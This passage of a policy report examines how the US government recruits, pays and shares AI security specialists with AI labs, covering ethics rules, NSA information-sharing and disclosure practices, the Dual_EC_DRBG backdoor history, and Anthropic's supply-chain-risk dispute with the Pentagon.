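Military service suits people who want training without a degree. A recruit might learn to defend networks, spend a few years in a cyber unit and leave with a clearance and practical experience. But recruits don't fully control where they go, and their pay depends on policies that can change at short notice.

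In October 2026 the Pentagon was about to introduce bonuses that paid more for greater skill, but cyber troops in at least one branch were expecting significant pay cuts (DefenseScoop, *The Pentagon's new cyber mastery incentive model promised a 'new era.'*, 2026). Two weeks later the Pentagon let the services keep their old bonuses for a year (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*, 2026). It has also approved awards of up to $2,500 for inventions and technical achievements (Harper, *Colby approves Pentagon policy for 'cyber operations-peculiar' monetary awards*, 2026). These awards are welcome, but they won't keep someone who has an offer from an AI company.

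### Fellowships and the US Tech Force

Policy fellowships suit people who would rather work on rules than defend networks. An outside organisation, such as Horizon, typically pays or supports a specialist while they work in a congressional office or an agency for a year or two. A fellow with a machine-learning background might help draft a bill like the one that would have required an AI Security Playbook. Fellows in Congress often don't need the highest clearances, so they can start sooner than a recruit at the NSA.

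Some government fellowships are for technologists. The U.S. Digital Corps, for example, places early-career technologists in federal agencies. It graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

The US Tech Force is the Trump administration's much larger version of this idea. OPM launched it in December 2025 to hire 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. More than two dozen companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and xAI, agreed to train or mentor the recruits and to consider hiring them afterwards.

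In April 2026, OPM opened a role for security specialists, titled Information Cybersecurity Specialist. CyberCorps students can also apply, MeriTalk noted, which gives them another way to meet their obligation. Trump ordered OPM on 2 June to expand hiring and placement for the role, according to Mayer Brown. OPM describes the job as protecting critical federal systems, so a recruit would probably learn to defend an agency's network and might never deal with an AI developer.

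| Date | Progress of the Tech Force |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OPM sets a goal of 1,000 people for the first group |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, of whom 10 have started |
| June 2026 | About 60 have started |
| November 2026 | About 500 have started |

These figures come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM hasn't said how many of the 500 are security specialists. Kupor, who runs OPM, said the programme was "going really well", and hiring sped up considerably after June. But the Energy Department's chief information officer complained that getting recruits into their jobs takes too long. Another official, Pete Waterman, posted that the preference for military veterans made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave over the post.

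The government had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers by the time the programme began, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026). The 500 recruits replace less than 3 per cent of them, and only for two years. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* suggests letting recruits move into other federal jobs without competing again, so that the government gets more from its investment.

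OPM is now adding versions for particular departments. OPM and the Pentagon launched War Force in July to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning and data (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). OPM has also told agencies that at least a third of their outside hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This may bring in people with recent training in AI, but they will need experienced colleagues to learn from, and many of them have left.

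### Direct hire

Experienced people can apply directly for a post. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff faster. Under direct-hire authority, for example, an agency that can show a severe shortage may skip the usual ranking of candidates and the veterans' preference. The manager can then make an offer to the first suitable person. These powers don't shorten the security clearance process, which often takes longer than choosing the candidate.

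The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses cyber staff. Mark Gorak, who helps manage its cyber workforce, said he would put candidates in a simulated network and have them do the job's tasks, with a strict time limit and AI to help. "I want to know if you can do the job today," he said (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). This should help self-taught hackers, and people from AI companies who lack the right certificates.

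### What is the AI National Security Strategic Reserve?

Some experts will never take a government job but might help in an emergency. The June memorandum gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who would help with national security problems "as needed". The White House described them as "top non-governmental experts", which could include engineers at AI labs, professors and independent security researchers.

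The reserve could help in a case like the encryption episode of 2026. With one, the NSA might have called in a dozen outside cryptographers to check the labs' findings and advise on which systems to replace first. But they would have needed clearances already. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and lists clearance times among its practical problems.

The memorandum doesn't specify pay, length of service, who could call the members up, or whether an employer must release them for service. Military reservists have a legal right to return to their civilian jobs, but an AI researcher would apparently depend on their employer's goodwill. The employer might hesitate, since the researcher could spend a month examining a competitor's model. OPM could solve some of these problems by hiring members as special government employees, an existing category for people who work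 up to 130 days a year.

As of early December, two months after the deadline, OPM doesn't appear to have announced any members, terms or way to apply. It may still have met the deadline, which was only for beginning the effort.

### Which skills are scarce?

The Pentagon is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, Gorak said. Yet it closed applications for cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Plenty of beginners are applying, so the Pentagon must mostly lack people who can already do the work, or the money and staff to train beginners.

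People who know both machine learning and security are probably the hardest to find for AI work. The NSA advertises for people with skills in mathematics and programming and experience of AI. A machine-learning researcher may know how a model stores what it has learned but not how an intruder moves through a network, while a security engineer often has the opposite gap. Universities have only recently begun to teach the two subjects together, and only about 3.5 per cent of CyberCorps graduates have doctorates. An applicant could show both skills by, for example, publishing a new attack on an open-weight model and a working defence against it.

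Incident responders reconstruct a break-in from incomplete records while the intruder may still be inside. At an AI lab they would also need to know which traffic is normal, because researchers routinely move enormous files. People usually learn these skills by working on real incidents.

Hardware specialists matter most at the top security levels that RAND defines. They might check whether a chip contains a hidden circuit or whether a device that limits the flow of data can be bypassed. Chip companies also compete to hire them.

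Threat analysts who can write for engineers are easy to overlook. An analyst might report that a foreign service is "increasing its interest" in a developer, but an engineer needs to know which accounts to check and what to look for. An analyst who has run servers will explain this better than one who has only written for ministers and generals.

The Pentagon is also making AI training compulsory for all its cybersecurity roles. That will help staff use AI and recognise attacks that involve it, but a short course won't prepare them to test a leading model.

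### Five years' pay

An engineer at the NSA would probably earn about as much as the agency's AI security mathematicians, whose salaries range from $132,751 to $197,200. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a current Tech Force notice for defence engineers, lists a range of $143,913 to $187,093. The midpoint of both ranges is about $165,000.

The top of the NSA's range is also the ordinary ceiling on federal salaries in 2026, so most special rates for technical staff can't exceed it. But Congress lets the NSA pay a limited number of specialists more, and in 2021 the Department of Homeland Security introduced a separate pay system for cyber staff, including those at CISA. When that system opened, its normal ceiling was the vice-president's salary of $255,800, though few people are likely to earn that much.

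AI developers pay far more. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI often advertised jobs for experienced security engineers at more than $300,000, plus shares. The table is based on an assumed salary of $320,000 and leaves out raises, bonuses and shares.

| Post | Salary a year | Over five years | Shortfall against the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, middle of the range | $165,000 | $825,000 | $775,000 |
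| NSA, top of the range | $197,200 | $986,000 | $614,000 |
| CISA, 2021 ceiling of the special system | $255,800 | $1,279,000 | $321,000 |
| AI developer | $320,000 | $1,600,000 | |

Taxes would take a large part of the difference in pay, and a house near Fort Meade costs less than one in San Francisco. Five years is also just long enough to earn a federal pension, which would pay the engineer in the middle of the NSA's range roughly $8,000 a year from age 62. Even so, she would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars, and possibly much more if the developer's shares did well.

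### What the salary leaves out

In return, NSA staff get to do work that no company can offer. With the right orders, they can lawfully break into a foreign spy agency's network, which would be a crime for a lab's security engineer. They can also read secret intelligence about attackers, and there are few other places to learn what the most capable states can do.

Job security used to be another attraction, but more than 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). Tech Force posts are also temporary. They last two years, and the notice for defence engineers allows four at most. Engineers at AI developers can lose their jobs just as suddenly, but they will usually find new ones more easily.

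NSA employees also give up some freedom to publish. They must submit writing about their work for review before publication, even after they leave, and they may never be able to describe their best results. These limits matter most to researchers, whose careers depend on published work. AI developers keep secrets too, but their staff can usually tell the next employer more about what they did.

### Is it wise to start in government?

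Some career advisers recommend starting in government because junior staff there get unusual responsibility and see real attacks by foreign states. They also say it is easier to move from government to a company, which brings a raise, than from a company to government, which brings a pay cut and months of vetting. Other advisers recommend starting in industry, where people learn current technology faster, can show their work to future employers and don't have to wait a year to begin.

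The evidence that starting in government helps a person's career is encouraging but incomplete. In a survey for NSF's report, 72 per cent of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above colleagues in similar posts. This suggests that the programme chooses or trains people well, but it doesn't show that government work improved their careers. The former intelligence officers now at OpenAI and Anthropic may have had many years of experience, which new recruits would lack. The companies behind the Tech Force have promised only to consider its alumni, and its first recruits won't finish their terms until 2028.

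Nearly half of the CyberCorps graduates in another survey had left their first post within three years. Some may have been disappointed, but many could have moved to a better job in the same agency. Nobody appears to have compared people who started in government with similar people who started in industry, which would be necessary to settle the question.

The pay gap matters less for new graduates than for experienced engineers. AI developers mostly want security engineers with experience, so a 23-year-old who joins the NSA is rarely turning down a $320,000 offer from one. She is more likely to be choosing between the NSA and an ordinary technology company. CyberCorps graduates from 2020 to 2025 earned an average of about $85,000, which is modest for this field but a reasonable start.

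The events of 2025 are a stronger reason for caution. The government can withdraw an offer any time before the first day of work, and a CyberCorps student who loses an offer this way still owes the service or the money. A graduate without that debt loses much less if she keeps her current job until the final offer arrives. Students who need the scholarship can reduce the risk by also applying to state governments and federally funded laboratories. Jobs there count towards the obligation, although the programme aims to place no more than a fifth of its graduates in them.

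## Who moves between government and AI companies, and under what rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited people who used to protect government secrets. The best-known recruits sit on boards or give advice. The companies say much less about the former officers who do daily security work.

| Person | Former government post | Role at the company | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | NSA director | Member of OpenAI's board | June 2024 |
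| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, for nearly 24 years | OpenAI's global head of corporate security | August 2025 |
| David Cohen | CIA deputy director | Anthropic's national security advisory council | 2025 |
| Dave Luber | NSA cybersecurity director | The same council | 2025 |
| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary | OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization | November 2026 |
| Unnamed recruits | CIA | OpenAI, in posts it hasn't described | Reported November 2026 |
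| Unnamed recruits | US intelligence agencies | Anthropic's "internal risk" jobs | Reported November 2026 |

Most of these details come from Constantin and from Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

### What each kind of post can contribute

Mahairas runs a corporate security team, which protects staff and executives, and is accountable for what it misses. OpenAI has advertised a post in the same field, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, for someone to build and manage secure facilities for government work and oversee the personnel checks it requires. OpenAI is therefore preparing to employ more people with clearances, and a recruit from the NSA might regain her access there.

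The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator of insider threats who can run a case for months, using security logs, access records and interviews. Applicants need a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, and the salary is $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI was looking for an ordinary internal-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator to protect secret manufacturing projects by comparing shipping and purchasing records with what employees and suppliers have been doing. A former FBI agent may already know how to do much of this work.

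Anthropic's internal-risk staff watch for threats among its employees and conduct sensitive interviews. The company is also advertising for an engineer to track the hacking groups that target AI labs.

A board member does none of this work but has more influence over money and priorities. Nakasone joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical decisions, according to OpenAI (2024). He could, for example, ask why the company had postponed an expensive security measure, and other directors would probably listen to a former head of the NSA. At Anthropic, Richard Fontaine, who formerly worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, sits on the trust that selects members of the company's board.

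Advisory councils are weaker, because executives can ignore them. Anthropic said its council would help it deepen partnerships with government and develop industry standards for national security uses of AI, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Cohen and Luber can explain how an agency is likely to react to a proposal or whom to call there, but neither one's job description includes guarding model weights.

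Some people doubt that security is the main reason for these appointments. According to Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), AI companies fear a fall in their share prices and want former agency chiefs who can win public contracts and reassure the administration. In Rogelberg's *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026), American University professor Gwanhoo Lee says OpenAI hires important officials to strengthen its business with government agencies.

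This explanation fits Driscoll well, since his job is to advise on how governments can use AI. It also fits Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official who now heads Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET's *Advisory Board* page. But the same explanation doesn't show why a company would pay former intelligence officers to investigate its own staff. Nakasone's appointment could serve both purposes.

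### Moves into government

Fewer people are known to have moved the other way, from AI companies into government. Palantir's Michael LoSapio will join them if the Senate confirms him as CISA's director. Britain's AISI has done better at attracting people from the labs, including its chief scientist and chief technology officer.

Owning shares in an AI company can be a bigger barrier to joining the government than lower pay. Section 208 of the US criminal code bars officials from working on a specific matter that would directly affect their finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The official can sell the shares, stay out of the matter or, in some cases, get a waiver. Staying out isn't practical for someone whose whole job is testing AI models. If a researcher with Anthropic shares joined CAISI, she would probably have to sell them, because her findings could affect their price. She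 could apply to defer the tax on the sale if she put the money into permitted investments, such as a diversified fund.

Selling is harder if the company is private and limits who may buy its shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November, which should make selling easier for its employees, although companies usually make staff wait some months after a listing before selling. Employees can't sell unvested shares, which they receive only by staying for a set period. They normally forfeit these when they leave, and at a fast-growing lab the forfeited shares can be worth more than several years of government salary.

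Recruits can also wait a long time for a clearance and then lose the job for political reasons. The Washington Post attributed Collin Burns's removal as CAISI's director to his past at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Either way, lab employees considering a government job have reason to ask whether the offer will last.

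### Borrowing people instead

Exchange programmes avoid some of these barriers by letting people keep their jobs while they work elsewhere. The United States has several, and their rules differ on which employers can take part.

| Programme | Which employers can take part | Who normally pays someone on loan to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | State and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits | The two employers agree how to share the cost |
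| Defense Department talent exchange | Private companies | The company |
| Intelligence agencies' talent exchange | Private companies | The company |
| US Tech Force | Partner companies can nominate staff; other people can apply themselves | The government |

Commercial AI labs can't use the first programme, so an OpenAI engineer can't join CAISI under it, though a professor can. The defence and intelligence exchanges are open to labs in principle and work in both directions. An NSA analyst could spend six months with a lab's security team and return with a much better idea of how the lab's engineers work. There appears to be no public record of a leading lab and the NSA exchanging security staff this way.

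The Tech Force only brings people into government. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) reports that companies can lend employees for two years, and that these employees take leave, keep their shares and options, and earn a government salary. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's public-sector business were among the first partners, but Anthropic was not on the list in Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force*. OPM later added companies including Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs, and the cloud security firm Wiz.

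The arrangement raised a legal problem because another criminal law forbids outside employers from topping up an official's salary, and shares that continue to vest during government service look rather like a top-up. The Justice Department decided in early 2026 that Tech Force recruits on leave could keep their unvested shares, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

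This removes a large financial penalty, but section 208 still applies. An engineer on leave from xAI couldn't help decide whether xAI's newest model counts as a covered frontier model. She might also have to stay out of the decision about OpenAI's, because delaying a competitor could benefit xAI. The people who know most about leading models therefore often can't examine them for the government. The engineer could more easily work on something that affects no particular developer, such as securing an agency's own network.

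Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) raised the question of conflicts of interest when the programme began. According to Fortune (2026), OPM promised safeguards, including limits on the role of people from companies in government purchasing. LawAI notes that recruits on loan must also go through the normal clearance process.

It is hard to tell how much companies have used the scheme. NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’* reports that partners offered little beyond general enthusiasm when asked about their plans. OPM hasn't said how many of the 500 recruits at work in November 2026 are on loan.

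### What US law restricts after someone leaves

American law mostly restricts whom former officials may contact and seldom limits which American companies they may join. Nakasone retired in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and could lawfully join OpenAI's board four months later.

The main law is section 207 of the criminal code. A former official who took a substantial part in a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, may never try to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf. If she only supervised the matter during her last year in government, the ban lasts two years. For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not ask their former agency for official action on any subject. A separate law bars the highest-ranking military officers and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the Defense Department, including some work behind the scenes, for up to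 two years.

Nakasone's waiting periods are over. Driscoll left the Army in September 2026, so he can't lobby any part of the Defense Department for OpenAI until September 2028. He can still tell OpenAI's staff how the Army makes decisions, as long as he isn't helping them prepare to lobby the department. OpenAI says part of his role is to help its teams understand what national security institutions need.

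The duty of secrecy lasts much longer. Anyone who receives classified information signs an agreement to protect it for life, and someone who reveals what the NSA learns from intercepted messages can go to prison for up to ten years. The duty to submit writing and speeches for review also continues. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld a similar duty for Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. The government didn't claim that the book contained secrets, but Snepp still had to give up his earnings from it.

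### An NSA analyst joins a lab

Suppose an NSA analyst earns $165,000 and spends 2026 helping an AI developer protect its model weights, under an agreement between the two organizations. She also visits two of the developer's competitors. In spring 2027 the developer offers her a job on its security team.

An NSA employee who starts discussing a job with an AI developer must stop working on matters that affect the developer's financial interests, because 18 U.S.C. § 208 treats those interests as her own. A colleague has to take over that work. Before she accepts the job, she should also ask the NSA's ethics lawyers for written advice about what she can do after she leaves.

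| | What she may do | What she may not do |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Work full time on the lab's defences; advise colleagues on what to ask the NSA; contact the NSA about a new attack | Press the NSA about any other agreement with the lab that she supervised in her last year there (this ban lasts two years) |
| At any time | Use her general skills and published information | Press any federal agency or court about the agreement she worked on; reveal classified information; use competitors' secrets |

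The one-year ban on contacting the agency doesn't apply to her because her pay is below the level for senior officials, so she can call the NSA on her first day to report a break-in. But she can't ask it to extend the 2026 agreement or send the lab more help under it. A colleague would have to make that request, though she can help the colleague prepare. If the lab and the NSA negotiate a new agreement in 2029, she could probably take part, but lawyers might disagree about whether it was really new.

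The limits on sharing what she knows will trouble her more often. For example, she may have learned from intercepted messages that a foreign service gets into companies' networks through one brand of router, and then find that brand in the lab's server room. She can't tell her colleagues why it worries her, and if she insists on replacing only those routers, they may guess the reason. The safest course is to ask the NSA to warn the lab directly, either in an unclassified notice or through someone with a clearance.

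She also remembers how one competitor isolates its model weights. That may be a trade secret even though it isn't classified, and the competitor could sue if she copied it. Developers would have little reason to show their defences to government advisers if those advisers could take the designs to their next employer.

She can still use her judgement. She knows how to investigate a break-in from incomplete logs, and she has learned not to assume an intruder has gone because the alarms have stopped. A lab that hires her for secret intelligence will either not get it or end up in court.

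### Britain can delay the job itself

British officials may need permission before they accept an outside job. Under the Business Appointment Rules, the government can make them wait, or attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying, for up to two years after they leave. Senior officials face the closest scrutiny, while junior ones generally need to apply only if the job raises a particular concern, for example because they have dealt with the company or know its competitors' secrets. An AISI researcher who had just tested OpenAI's unreleased model might therefore have to wait before joining Google DeepMind, whereas a researcher in the same position in the United States could usually start at once.

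The rules are weaker than they sound, because they depend mainly on employment contracts and on people's concern for their reputations. The committee that advised on the most senior cases couldn't punish anyone, and the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on former ministers. Shortly before it closed, the committee let Rishi Sunak, who had set up AISI as prime minister, become an adviser to Anthropic. Its condition was that he not lobby the government for the company until two years after leaving office.

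Britain's secrecy law is stricter for intelligence staff than for other officials. If a current or former member of GCHQ or MI5 reveals anything about the agency's intelligence work without permission, prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years.

### Does movement drain government or spread skill?

The only systematic count covers the jobs people are hired to do, but not where they worked before. Ma gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Some of these people may have come from banks or other technology companies rather than government.

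So far, the government has lost far more security staff through its own decisions than AI labs can have hired away. Even if all 71 of the 2026 recruits had come straight from federal agencies, they would equal only about 7 per cent of the staff CISA lost through cuts and departures. Some of the best-known recruits had already left government. Nakasone had retired, and Cohen's CIA post had ended with the Biden administration.

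But total numbers may not show the loss of a few people who are hard to replace. The NSA doesn't publish the size of the AISC or how many of its staff leave. If, say, 30 people there can discuss model security with a lab's engineers, losing five would be serious, and training and clearing their replacements could take more than a year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". Companies can respond by raising salaries, which agencies mostly can't do. The exchange is also uneven, because people who leave government for a lab tend to stay in industry, while Tech Force recruits return to industry after two years.

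Movement between government and AI companies plausibly spreads skill, but the evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI's staff found the recording device in the company's executive conference room about a year after Mahairas took over corporate security. That is one good result, and outsiders don't know what the team has missed. No study appears to have compared labs that employ former intelligence officers with labs that don't.

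Trust is even harder to measure. A lab's security chief who once worked at the NSA will know which warnings to take seriously and may be able to reach the right person at night. This helps most when the official channels are confused, as they have been at CISA. It also favours rich companies, because a small start-up has no former NSA director to make calls on its behalf.

Familiarity can also make officials too lenient. A government tester who hopes to work at a lab in two years has a reason not to annoy it, and section 208 doesn't apply until she starts looking for a job there. A British-style waiting period would reduce the temptation to go easy on the lab, but it might put good people off government work. Such a period makes more sense for the few officials who judge unreleased models than for the many who help companies defend their networks.

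Two-way exchanges look like the best way to spread skill without losing people, since an analyst who spends six months at an AI lab comes back. Whether they are enough depends on how many specialists are leaving for good. To find out, the NSA and CISA could ask departing staff where they are going and publish yearly totals without naming anyone.

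## Does government help work, and why might a company refuse it?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether government help prevents thefts from AI developers. A study would have to compare companies that accept help with similar ones that don't, but there are only a handful of leading developers. A developer may also never notice a theft, and an agency that stops one may have to keep it secret. The closest evidence comes from audits of how the US government shares warnings with other industries, and most of it is discouraging.

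### What auditors have found

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies to send it threat information. CISA runs the resulting system, Automated Indicator Sharing. A company that spots a hostile server can submit the server's address, and other participants' computers can then block it automatically.

The department's inspector general has audited the system several times. More organisations joined in 2019 and 2020 and shared much more information, but it was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participation then fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, The Record reported. Over the same period, the number of shared threat indicators fell by 93 per cent, according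 to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped contributing, so the system had probably depended on very few sources. The next audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the system's future.

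Congress's audit office, the GAO, studied 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations for its 2023 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. It found six obstacles to sharing threat information, each mentioned by at least a third of those studied. One was delay, which could give a thief time to copy a model's weights many times over. The FBI briefed one organisation about a threat some five months after its discovery, according to HSToday's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Needs to Address Information Sharing Performance Measures and Methods*.

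GAO also asked the White House's cyber office to start measuring the results of sharing. The office agreed that such measures were missing but rejected the recommendation. The inspectors general of several agencies report to Congress every two years, but on the unclassified system they mainly estimate how many indicators agencies shared, as GAO noted in 2025. These estimates count a useless address the same as a warning that stops a break-in.

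Specific warnings get better results. For example, an NSA alert to companies that carry military cargo led them to fix dangerous flaws within hours. According to The Washington Times (2024), an NSA official told a conference that the agency had learned hackers were targeting one company's equipment, bought one of the devices for its experts to examine, and worked with four companies to limit the danger. Both accounts come from the NSA, which can choose which successes to report. But they are consistent with the audits, which mostly criticise mass sharing.

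This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, because there are few enough of them that an analyst could write a warning for one lab's systems. In 2024, Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said she was forming a small number of partnerships with leading AI companies, which she didn't name, and wanted "quality over quantity". Auditors with clearances could check how many warnings the NSA sent these companies, how long each took, and whether the company found an intruder as a result. They could then publish the totals without revealing secrets.

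### Does the NSA keep flaws to itself?

A company might refuse help because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If the agency finds a flaw in a common brand of router, it can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. If it keeps the flaw secret, an AI lab that uses the same router remains exposed.

American agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the rules that the White House published in November 2017:

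1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the maker submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA acts as the secretariat and tells the other agencies, normally within one working day.
2. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Commerce and Homeland Security Departments as well as the CIA and the Defense Department.
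4. An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials try to tell the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The rules favour disclosure in most cases, but an agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier, for example, can prevent agencies from disclosing a flaw. The rules also predate today's AI models, and it isn't obvious whether a trick for getting round a model's safeguards would count as a flaw.

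Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the government's first public count. The count didn't include how many they kept secret, so outsiders can't work out the proportion. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed, but this doesn't show whether it used them first or how serious the undisclosed ones were. The NSA had kept one Windows flaw secret for years when hackers stole its tool for exploiting it. They published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to cripple computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

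The conflict of interest is therefore real, but it is a weak reason to refuse a warning. The NSA will keep some flaws secret whether or not a developer talks to it, and a developer that refuses all contact loses the warnings the agency is willing to give. But the developer shouldn't treat the NSA's silence about a product as evidence that the product is safe.

### A standard with a possible back door

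Companies have more reason to distrust the NSA's technical designs because of the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. NIST, the US standards laboratory, included it in a 2006 standard with the NSA's backing.

The method relied on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points combine by a fixed rule, so that one can multiply a point by a whole number. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator held a secret number *s* and did two things:

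- It calculated *sQ* and released most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
- It calculated *sP* and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret.

Whoever chose the points could have started with a number *d* and set *P = dQ*. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, and therefore the next secret, which would let the eavesdropper predict every number the generator produced from then on. Without *d*, getting from *sQ* to *sP* is too slow to be practical.

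Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but the standard stayed in place. In 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*. In 2015, the agency's former research director said it was regrettable that the NSA had kept supporting the method after the 2007 discovery.

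Other attackers can use a back door too. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Somebody had replaced *Q* with a different point, presumably one whose matching number they knew.

An AI lab can protect itself by treating the NSA's warnings differently from the designs it recommends. If the NSA reports a hostile server, the lab can check the report against its own logs. If the agency recommends a chip or an encryption method, the lab should adopt it only after independent experts have been able to examine it. That examination would be hardest for the special equipment at RAND's top security levels, because the NSA might not reveal the attacks it used to test it.

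Walter insisted that the Collaboration Center's partnerships play no part in offensive operations, a claim outsiders can't verify. She also denied that the partnerships make companies targets, arguing that foreign states attack these companies anyway. That is plausible for a leading AI lab, though a foreign customer might still object to the partnership.

### When the adviser is also a customer

The government wants to use developers' models as well as protect them. The NSA, for example, has tested whether Anthropic's Mythos can find weaknesses in foreign networks. Former NSA official Vinh Nguyen argues in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment of the June memorandum that national security agencies depend on AI they didn't build and can't easily stop using, so they try to gain influence over the companies that make it.

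This could make a developer afraid to refuse a military request, because the government might then stop warning it about spies. The counterargument is that different officials handle contracts and security, and that an agency has its own reasons to protect a model it uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how separate the contract and security relationships are.

By 2025 Anthropic was working closely with the Pentagon. It had obtained an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of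 Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions on its models. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within days, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

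| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work as needed |

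In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had first suggested that the company could alter Claude or switch it off during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it couldn't access models already installed on military systems. The government then argued that a future version might be poisoned. Lin noted that, the day after the designation was signed, a Pentagon official had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a contract. She found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had no power to make its contractors boycott Anthropic.

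The appeals court saw the same dispute differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests. A recent disagreement over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

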